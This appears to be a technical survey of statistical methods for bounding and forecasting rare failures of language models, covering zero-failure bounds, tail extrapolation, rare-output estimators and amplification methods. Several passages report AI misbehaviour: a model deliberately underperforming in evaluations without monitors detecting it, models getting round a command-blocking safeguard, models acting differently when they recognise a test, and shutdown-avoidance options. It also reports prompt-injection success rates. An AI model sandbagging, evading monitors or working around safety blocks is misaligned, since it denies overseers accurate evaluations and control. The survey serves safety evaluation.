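$$s_A \approx \frac{m}{b},\qquad s_B \approx \frac{m}{a},\qquad \text{total failures} \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

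If grader A finds 8 failures, grader B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, A catches about 60% of failures and B about 75%. The estimated total is 13, one more than the 12 they found between them. The method assumes that the graders miss failures independently. Confident errors that both graders miss make the estimated catch rates too high and the estimated total too low. The formulas give no estimate when neither grader finds any failures.

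When most cases are passes, overall agreement between graders is a poor measure of whether they would notice a failure, because graders who miss failures can still agree on the passes. The raters in *PresenceBench* disagreed on only one of 360 cases, but 347 of those cases counted as passes.

### Repeated and related prompts

The upper limit on the failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test of an automated evaluator with no false admissions. The limit is 13.9% if each of the 20 components counts as one trial, and 5.4% if each of the 54 combinations of component and operating condition does. The lower figure is justified only if results for the same component under different conditions are independent.

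Test prompts often come from templates, so their outcomes are related. If each template produces m prompts and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 2,000 prompts built from 200 templates, with ρ = 0.1, the effective number of prompts, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is about 1,050, and the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.28%. With 80 templates of 25 prompts each, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 590 and the bound is 0.51%. Kaur warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into the zero-failure formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates.

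Repeated runs of one prompt add little information about other prompts, but they improve the measurement of that prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts.

Attack tests show the same clustering. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The lower measured rate of 2.0% suggests that some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others, so repeated attempts often hit the same weakness.

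### Prompts and behaviour outside the test

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. If failures occur mostly on inputs that the test rarely includes, the rate in use can be far above the bound. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure of similarity, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 on average with each other, but only 0.057 with the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, so the test sets could still resemble the requests of real attackers.

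The success rate of the same type of attack can depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. If the trials were independent, this gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate in that environment. In a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time.

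To forecast failures on untested inputs, Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Audits of live traffic avoid any mismatch between the two, but they can only begin once people are using the model.

The model must also behave in the test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may follow rules that it would break elsewhere, and more trials do not correct for that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it, at least when researchers pushed it to evade them. The experiment does not show that the model does this unprompted.

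### Zeros in system cards

The Astra card includes several results of zero. In one test, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the tested model fails if it then retries a similar command or finds a way around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, failed in 5% of runs, and in 0.3% it exploited a gap in the blocking system. Astra made no such attempts.

OpenAI's description of this test doesn't give the number of runs, but Sol's 0.3% failure rate implies a minimum. At least one Sol run must have failed, and one failure rounds to 0.3% only if there were at least 286 runs. If Astra had only 286 runs and no failures, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000 runs and no failures, the upper bound would be 0.1%. In either case the rate has clearly fallen from 5%, but the test doesn't establish how low it is now.

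The card also has a table of harmful outcomes in simulated office work, which lists 0.0% for destructive actions and for weakening security. The table doesn't give the number of runs, and 0.0% could be any share below 0.05%, rounded to one decimal place. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere. Astra did misbehave in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, with about half as many serious flags as Sol.

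Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gives margins of error for most results, but not for perfect scores. On harmful requests about child safety, Claude Sonnet 5 gave harmless responses 99.95% of the time, with a margin of ±0.05%, while Opus 5 scored 100.00% with no margin. The usual formula for the standard error of a share x is

$$\sqrt{\frac{x(1-x)}{n}}$$

which is zero when x is 1, however small the test. The exact interval doesn't have this defect. If Sonnet's margin is one standard error, it implies roughly 2,000 independent responses, and if it is a 95% margin, roughly 7,700. With the same number of responses, the upper bound for Opus 5 would be 0.15% or 0.04%. If the prompts in the seven test languages are translations of one another, the effective number is smaller and the bound is higher.

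The perfect score also covers only single requests. In longer conversations about child safety, which Anthropic graded against a separate rubric, Opus 5 responded appropriately 86% of the time without a system prompt.

A result of zero failures is easier to interpret alongside the number of cases tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a strong result for a browser agent, but it doesn't show that prompt injection is solved.

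In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures described how the trials depended on one another. To interpret a result of zero failures, a reader needs the number of independent prompts, the runs per prompt, the share of failures that the grader catches, and an exact upper bound on the failure rate with its confidence level.

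The count of failures also has to use the same unit as the number of trials. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, and the exact interval for that share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card didn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so a reader can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

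## Forecasting failures on inputs that were not tested

A test in which a model never fails can still help predict failures if the tester measures the model's probability of failing on each input. A model may answer two inputs correctly even though it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on one and a 1 in a billion chance of failing on the other. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures on a much larger number of inputs. The method suits failures whose risk comes mostly from a few unusual inputs.

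### Fitting a line to the tail

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of each of m test inputs. If the failure is a known string, this takes a single pass through the model per input. Otherwise, the tester samples many outputs per input and calculates the share that fail, which takes more compute and can't measure very small probabilities.

The tester then converts each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

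$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p. It is −2.44 for a probability of 1 in 100,000, −1.93 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.37 for one half. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a line through the scores can't produce a forecast outside that range.

Next, the tester ranks the scores and keeps the ten highest. The survival function S(ψ) is the share of all inputs with a score above ψ, and i/m is a simple estimate of it at the input ranked i. With 1,000 inputs, log S is −6.9 at the highest score and −4.6 at the tenth. Least squares then fits a line through the ten points:

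$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that only one input in n reaches, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The term log n − b in the last line of the derivation by Jones and colleagues has a sign error. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct formula. The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

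Suppose the fit gives a = −3 and b = −12.7. The table shows the resulting forecasts.

| n | Q(n) | Failure probability of the one-in-n input |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.16 | 4.1% |
| 100,000 | −0.40 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 50% |

About one input in a million would therefore fail at least half the time, although the worst input in a test of 1,000 would typically fail only once in 1,000 runs. The tenth-worst input would fail about 4 times in 10 million runs, so the tester would need token probabilities to measure a rate that low.

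Averaging p over all inputs on the line also gives an overall failure rate of 1.8 per 100,000 requests. A test that runs 1,000 inputs once each would show no failures 98% of the time, but 100,000 requests would include at least one failure 84% of the time.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many samples tends towards one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log survival is nearly linear at high values. Jones and colleagues expect this form by analogy with pre-training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The method still has to be justified by its results, because the analogy is only suggestive and because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, even a normal distribution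 has a log survival that keeps curving downwards, although its maxima tend towards the Gumbel form.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments tested whether requests for hazardous technical information would succeed. For each of 19 topics, a language model wrote 100,000 requests, and Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model being tested would give one specific harmful answer to each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

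The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases. A log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release a model that will fail.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Using more test inputs reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 inputs to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, which barely improved with more data.

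The linear fit's advantage over the log-normal fit was greater for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues forecast this frequency for elicitation-probability thresholds so high that almost no test input reached them. The linear fit was off by 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal fit by 3.7. Averaging the linear fit's forecasts over many random test sets halved its error, so much of the error came from which inputs happened to be in each test set.

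The average error in forecasts of aggregate risk, the chance of any failure at all, was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. Forecasts this rough probably couldn't rank two checkpoints whose failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

A model can give the same information in many wordings, and a specific answer covers only one of them. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a key term. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement must come from the narrower range of possible values, because the smallest non-zero probability that 100 samples can yield is 1%. The forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether any request would produce the key term more than half the time.

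The method also worked on inputs that were not designed as attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for ordinary roles in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown. When no prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.19 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. A model's choices on such questions may differ from its behaviour on open-ended tasks.

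All these forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many inputs as the test, and both sets of inputs came from the same source. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of inputs, but they couldn't check this without generating that many. They gave no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts.

### Why forecasts are too high or too low

The worst of n inputs would exceed even an exact Q(n) about 63% of the time, so Q(n) is not an upper bound. This is because the chance that none of the inputs exceeds it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%. The forecasts in the misuse experiments were too low only 34% of the time, which suggests that the fitted line tends to be too high.

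Schwarzer and Niekum explain this tendency by splitting the forecast error, which they define as the forecast score minus the highest score that occurs in use:

$$\text{error} \approx T + C - G$$

A remainder becomes negligible for smooth tails as the test grows.

T, the rank term, comes from random variation in the ten highest scores and exists even when the true tail is perfectly straight. It arises partly because scatter in the scores makes the fitted line too flat, so the line reaches a higher score at any given depth. On average, forecasts exceed the true Q(n) by 1.37/|a| when the model is used on 10 times as many inputs as were tested, 2.10/|a| at 100 times and 2.84/|a| at 1,000 times. If the true tail had a = −3 and b = −12.7, forecasts from 1,000 inputs to 100,000 would average a score of 0.31 instead of −0.40, which corresponds to a failure probability of 48% instead of 23%.

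C is the curvature term. The forecast is too high if the true tail drops faster than a straight line, and tends to be too low if the tail drops more slowly, because very bad inputs are then more common than the line predicts.

G is the shortfall that occurs when a rare kind of bad input is missing from the test but appears in use. Suppose this kind makes up a share ε of inputs. The chance that a test of m inputs misses it and n later inputs include it is

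$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]$$

With m = 1,000, n = 100,000 and a share of 1 in 20,000, this chance is 94%. The fit then describes only ordinary inputs. If the worst input of the missing kind has a higher score than the worst ordinary one, G is the difference between them. G can easily be larger than the overshoot, and no correction based on the test scores can recover it, because the test contains no information about that kind of input.

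The same analysis on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, shows how much tails vary. Schwarzer and Niekum scored the conversations by several measures, including response length, toxicity and the probability of a harmful first word, and forecast from 5,000 conversations to 50,000. The mean error varied by score from −0.66 to +2.46, in units where the rank term averages +0.79. A likely cause of the large positive errors is that some scores have a ceiling, and the forecast line keeps rising past it.

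The exact sizes of the errors are uncertain. The paper reports that a different sampling method changed the mean errors by at most about 25%, but its own figures for response length, 1.85 and 0.96, differ by more than that. The errors for the three scores it compares were positive under both methods.

### Training for predictable failures

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, a developer can try to train the model so that the line fits better. Schwarzer and Niekum call their objective the forecastability loss. Each training step randomly divides a pool of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stands for use. The loss is the weighted sum of squared gaps between the forecast and actual scores in the larger set:

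$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\left(\hat{Q}_j - Y_j\right)^2$$

Here $Y_j$ is the score ranked j, $\hat{Q}_j$ is the line's forecast for that rank, and the sum covers only ranks beyond the reach of the test set. Training on this loss alone often made models worse, because the loss also falls when the actual risk rises to match a forecast that was too high. The researchers therefore block any update that would raise an input's risk, and they penalise departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

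Two small experiments tested the method. In the first, Qwen3-0.6B had a one-word password in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. The risk was the probability that the model's next token would be the password. Each test set had 44 prompts, and the larger set had 891, including a few attacks optimised against the model. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while ordinary fine-tuning against leaks reduced it by a factor of less than 20.

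Both kinds of training made the worst prompt's leak probability about 40 orders of magnitude smaller. At that level, the password would never leak in practice, so a more accurate forecast would not help an operator. The forecastability loss still had a practical advantage, because it changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much as the other training did. Squared error improved by a factor of 1.4 (standard error 0.24) with the larger Qwen3-8B, in only three training runs.

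The other experiment used a small network that steers through an 8-by-8 grid and must avoid traps. About 1.5 in 1,000 layouts were dense with traps. The new loss reduced squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction of the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new loss and 26 for ordinary fine-tuning. In both experiments, the researchers built the rare kind of input themselves and included it in the training pool. The method has not yet been tested on a kind of failure that the developer doesn't know about.

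### Estimating the rate of a single-token output

If the tester can describe the inputs as a probability distribution, they can also estimate the failure rate directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study this for greedy decoding, where each input either produces a given token or doesn't. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They measured the true rate of each token by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then chose target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and allowed each estimation method 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of the target tokens.

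Two of the four estimators use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that favours the target token and reweights the results to the original one:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's logit.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) changes an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it can exploit combinations of tokens.

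The others extrapolate from the model's internal values and don't need to find an input that triggers the target:

- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the last layer's values into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 samples become 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the parts are independent.
- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one and fits a bell curve to the gap.

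The table gives each method's average loss, with lower values for better estimates. The constant is the best single guess for all targets.

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. MHIS did better than ITGIS only in the larger models, perhaps because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. Importance sampling fails when inputs that trigger the output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

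These estimators are far from ready for auditing a deployed model, because real prompts don't consist of independently drawn tokens and most failures of interest are longer than one token. The line fit of Jones and colleagues needs only a sample of inputs and can handle longer outputs, but it depends on an assumption about the tail.

### Scoring estimates of very small probabilities

Comparing such estimators requires a suitable measure of error. Squared error doesn't work, because it ignores large relative errors in tiny probabilities. Estimating 1 in a million when the truth is 1 in a billion gives a smaller squared error than being 20% too high on a probability of 1 in 100,000. Wu and Hilton therefore used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate $\hat{p}$:

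$$D = \frac{p}{\hat{p}} - \log\frac{p}{\hat{p}} - 1$$

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often returned. Wu and Hilton solved this by adjusting each method's outputs with a curve fitted to true probabilities for other tokens. A user wouldn't have those probabilities in practice, and the adjustment may make methods that return many zeros look more accurate than they are.

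Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this loss with one that stays finite at zero:

$$B = \int_{p}^{\hat{p}} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε = 0, setting α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too high gives the same loss as one ten times too low. For any α above zero, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so the asymmetry doesn't reward exaggerating a known probability. To compare targets of different rarity, the researchers multiply B by a power of p that cancels its dependence on scale.

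They also tested a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which works on the model's internal values. It starts with random values, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes altered copies of them and repeats with a stricter cut-off each time. It then multiplies together the shares that passed each cut-off to get the estimate. If half pass each time, the estimate after 20 rounds is about 1 in a million.

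The best estimator depended on the loss. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it usually overestimates and so avoids the heavy penalty for low estimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice should depend on the use. False alarms that would make an estimator useless for routine monitoring may be acceptable in an audit for catastrophic failures. The direction of error matters for tail forecasts too. Their average log error treats high and low forecasts alike, so a developer should also check how often they were too low.

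### Signs that a forecast is unreliable

The simplest check on a tail forecast is to plot log survival against the score. If the points with the highest scores bend or contain a bump, a straight line is the wrong model. The tester can also refit the line with five or twenty points instead of ten. Schwarzer and Niekum expect more points to help when the tail is nearly straight and to hurt when it curves or mixes different kinds of input. A forecast is unreliable if it changes drastically with the number of points or when the tester removes a single input.

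Another check is to forecast part of the test from the rest. With 1,000 inputs, the tester can fit the line to 100, forecast the worst of the other 900, and repeat this with many random splits. If these forecasts are far off or mostly too low, the tester has reason to reject the forecast for untested inputs. Passing this check supports a forecast for about ten times as many inputs as the full test, but gives much less support to a forecast for a million times as many.

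The measured probabilities can also be too coarse. If the tester samples each input 100 times and fewer than ten inputs ever fail, there aren't enough usable scores for the fit. Jones and colleagues raised the number of samples per input to 500 in such cases.

None of these checks can reveal a kind of input that is absent from the whole test. By the same calculation as the 3/n bound, a test of 1,000 random inputs has a 5% chance of missing a kind that makes up 0.3% of traffic, and a 90% chance of missing one that makes up 0.01%. The forecast also fails if users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model. The tester should therefore compare the test with recent traffic and known attacks, and run a separate test for any missing kind of input.

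## Making a suppressed failure frequent in order to measure it

When a failure is rare across samples, counting it directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Several methods from 2026 avoid most of these runs by sampling from an altered version of the model in which the failure is common. They measure the failure rate there and use it to calculate the rate in the unaltered model.

The clearest example is the constant-time task of Reichherzer and colleagues, in which a parser counts a failure when Qwen3-8B compares two secret strings with an ordinary equality test. Their October 2026 method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), makes this failure common by reversing the change fine-tuning made to the token probabilities.

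### A path between two checkpoints

ALE uses the fine-tuned checkpoint N and the checkpoint M from which the fine-tuning started. The paper calls M the base model, although Qwen3-8B had already been through instruction tuning, so "starting model" is more accurate. For each possible next token u after the text h, the effect of fine-tuning is

$$d(u \mid h) = \log \frac{p_M(u \mid h)}{p_N(u \mid h)}$$

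which is positive if fine-tuning made the token less probable. A family of altered models then follows from

$$p_\alpha(u \mid h) = \frac{p_M(u \mid h)}{Z_\alpha(h)}\; e^{\alpha\, d(u \mid h)}$$

where $Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the starting model. Positive values continue past the starting model, away from the fine-tuned one. To generate an answer, a program runs both checkpoints on the text so far, combines their probabilities, samples a token and repeats. The weights don't change.

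Along this path, the logarithm of the odds between any two tokens changes linearly with α. Suppose the first token alone decides whether the code fails, and the odds of the wrong token are 1 to 50,000 in the fine-tuned model and 1 to 10,000 in the starting model. Moving from the fine-tuned model to the starting model multiplies the odds by five, and so does each further step of the same size. After 4.5 further steps, the odds are about 0.14, so the code fails in about 12% of runs, or one in eight.

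A value of α suits only one pair of checkpoints. Longer fine-tuning changes the probabilities more, so each step is larger and the failure rate approaches 100% in fewer steps.

### Choosing where to measure

A batch of answers contains too few failures if the amplification is too weak. If it is too strong, nearly every answer fails, and the failure rate can no longer grow as fast as it did when failures were rare. The tester could find a good setting by labelling answers at many values of α, but this would use up the labels that the method is meant to save.

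Reichherzer and colleagues therefore scan the path without labels. At each α, they generate 128 answers and estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(α), the average of log($p_\alpha$/$p_M$) over answers from the altered model. It measures how far the altered model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If only the share of failures changed, from q in the starting model to P, the divergence would be

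$$D = P\log\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

When every answer fails, this equals −log q. The level at which D stops rising therefore gives a value for q, and the formula converts every other measured D into an approximate failure rate. For example, if D levels off at 9.2, q is about 1 in 10,000, and a D of 0.60 corresponds to a failure rate of about 10%.

Amplification also changes which failing and which passing answers the model writes, so these rates are too crude to use as estimates. ALE uses them only to find where the logarithm of the rate rises at a steady pace. It picks the highest such stretch and measures at its upper end. In the constant-time task, the upper end is α = 4.5, and the stretch is the same one the researchers had chosen by eye from labelled results.

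### The slope from one batch

At the chosen setting α*, the tester draws a fresh batch of answers and labels them. The batch gives the failure rate at α*, but calculating back also requires the slope of the log rate. ALE obtains it from the same batch. The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers, so differentiating its logarithm gives

$$\frac{d\log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha} = \sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\; G_\alpha(y), \qquad G_\alpha(y) = \frac{\partial \log p_\alpha(y)}{\partial\alpha}$$

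$G_\alpha(y)$ is called the score of answer y. The fractions are the probabilities of the individual answers given that a failure occurred, so the slope is the average score among failures. Each score is a sum over the answer's tokens:

$$G_\alpha(y) = \sum_t \Bigl[d(y_t \mid h_t) - \sum_u p_\alpha(u \mid h_t)\,d(u \mid h_t)\Bigr]$$

The bracket compares the effect of fine-tuning on the chosen token with its average effect on the alternatives. The program already calculated the probabilities needed for this comparison while generating the answer.

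Suppose the altered model writes one form of the failure 9% of the time, with a score of 1.5, and a second form 3% of the time, with a score of 1.9. The average score, weighted by frequency, is (0.09 × 1.5 + 0.03 × 1.9)/0.12 = 1.6. Raising α by 0.01 would therefore raise the total failure rate by about 1.6% of its current value.

With m failures in n answers and an estimated slope $\hat s$, the estimate for any setting β is

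$$\hat P(\beta) = \frac{m}{n}\, e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$$

In the constant-time task, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at α* = 4.5. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps from α*, so with a slope of 1.6, assumed here for illustration, its estimated failure rate is 0.121 × e^(−1.6 × 5.5), or about 2 in 100,000. The starting model is 4.5 steps away, which gives about 9 in 100,000.

Small errors in the slope matter because the formula multiplies them by the distance. With a slope of 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 3.2 in 100,000, and with 1.7 it would be 1.1 in 100,000.

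A straight-line extrapolation can also be wrong if the true curve bends. In the single-token example, the exact slope of the log rate is 1.61 when the failure is rare but only 1.41 at α = 4.5, where the curve has begun to level off. Extrapolating from α = 4.5 gives 5.2 in 100,000, although the true rate is 2 in 100,000. Extrapolating from α = 3 would give 2.1 in 100,000, but a batch of 1,024 would contain only about 13 failures, too few to estimate the slope precisely.

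### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with independent direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task. The estimate was within a factor of three of the count in 37 of them, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Twenty-nine of the combinations involved single expressions like the constant-time comparison, and the other 12 involved whole functions from CWEval, a benchmark that tests generated code for security faults. The median error was a factor of 1.36 for expressions and 1.39 for functions.

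These results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. They cover only cases where a direct count had found at least five failures, so they don't show how ALE performs on rarer failures.

The total looks better because it excludes a task about web addresses. ALE gives no estimate if more than half of the amplified answers fail, and in that task 698 of 1,024 did. Without this limit, ALE's two estimates for the task would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high, and including them would make the result 37 of 43. The researchers added the limit after collecting the direct counts for that task.

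ALE saves labels more than it saves computation. For the single expressions, it used 14,300 labelled answers and about 36,000 unlabelled ones, while a competing method used 56,100 labelled answers. The saving matters mainly when a person or a slow test, rather than a fast parser, has to judge each answer.

None of the 41 estimates separates confident errors from low-confidence ones. But the score formula holds for any fixed set of answers, so a tester could estimate the rate of confident errors directly by counting only failures whose sequence confidence under the fine-tuned model exceeds the acceptance threshold.

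### Importance sampling and missing kinds of failure

The same batch allows a second calculation that doesn't assume a straight line. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model, called the proposal, and weights each failure by how much more or less probable it is in the target model:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{fails}} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{proposal}}(y_i)}$$

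This estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failing answer that the target can. An estimate from a single batch can still be badly wrong if the proposal makes some kinds of failure common and leaves others rare.

Suppose a broader check on the constant-time task also flags a hand-written loop that stops at the first difference between the strings. In 100,000 runs, the fine-tuned model writes the equality test once and the loop nine times, so the true failure rate is 10 in 100,000. Amplification raises the equality test to 12% but leaves the loop at 9 in 100,000. A batch of 1,024 has a 91% chance of containing no loops, in which case the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. If one loop appears, its weight is 1, and the estimate jumps to about 99 in 100,000, roughly ten times the true rate.

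Both errors occurred in the CWEval tests. In an encryption task, the fine-tuned model failed in 21 of 175,104 direct runs, but none of its failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Importance sampling on ALE's batch gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 75, while extrapolation from the same batch was too high by a factor of only 1.3. In the YAML task, importance sampling was too high by a factor of 11 for one checkpoint because a single rare answer accounted for most of the estimate.

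The YAML task is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems. The extrapolated estimate was within 14% of the direct count for one checkpoint but 8 times too low for the next. None of the directly counted failures involved the unsafe loader that the test was meant to catch. The first estimate may have been close by luck.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimate for all seven function targets where amplification reproduced at least 90% of the failures found by direct counting. Extrapolation's estimate was too high for all seven, once by a factor of five. This share, called coverage, counts a failure as reproduced if its program also appeared under amplification. An auditor can't use coverage to choose between the methods, because calculating it requires the direct count.

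Extrapolation can also miss a kind of failure that amplification doesn't affect. In the loop example, the slope would come almost entirely from equality tests, so the extrapolated estimate would also be about 1 in 100,000.

A formula from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, shows why making failures common isn't enough. If the proposal fails with probability r, the relative variance of the estimate is

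$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where χ² measures the mismatch between the two models' mixes of failures and is zero when the mixes are identical. In the loop example, the first term in the brackets is about 7 and the second is about 9,000. Sampling the fine-tuned model directly would give about 10,000. Failures are 1,200 times as common in the amplified model, yet the estimate is hardly more precise.

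The observed weights don't show whether the batch is missing some of the target's failures. A common check is the effective sample size ratio, $(\sum w_i)^2/(m\sum w_i^2)$ for m failures, which equals 1 when all the weights are the same. A batch that contains only equality tests could have a ratio of 1 and still miss 90% of the target's failures. Yang and colleagues warn that the ratio can't rule out such gaps.

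Stronger amplification can make an estimate worse without any visible sign. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved their proposal three steps beyond ALE's setting, the median error of importance sampling stayed at 1.33, but one estimate became 283 times too low. The answer that had supplied 99% of that estimate at two steps was missing from the batch at three steps.

Yang and colleagues try to preserve coverage by training the proposal. They adjust a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalise the copy for departing from the original model's token probabilities. They tested this on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a given token, in GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. This is a strong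 result at such low rates, but the penalty can't recover kinds of failure that the training signal ignores, and token events are much simpler than faults in code.

### Other ways to reach the failure

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures With 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) use a similar path, between the tested model and a less safe variant of it. Their method, logit-path extrapolation, instead labels answers at several settings and fits a line to the log rates below 50%. The 30-fold saving applies to ranking prompts, where the method separated those that had produced at least one failure in 100,000 runs from those that had produced none. It doesn't measure the error of the estimated rates. In Reichherzer and colleagues' tests with equal numbers of labels, a fit to four settings had a median error of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

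Steered proposals don't require a second checkpoint. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector to the model's internal values to make the failure more likely, and applies importance sampling. The vector is the difference between the average internal values for examples with and without the behaviour. The method uses a labelled pilot to choose the vector's strength and two safeguards. One safeguard mixes the steered token probabilities with the target model's, and the other returns to the target model after a set number of tokens. If half of the mixture comes from the target model, each token can contribute a factor of at most 2 to the importance weight. Over 100 tokens the weight could still reach 2^100, but switching to the target model after five tokens limits it to 32.

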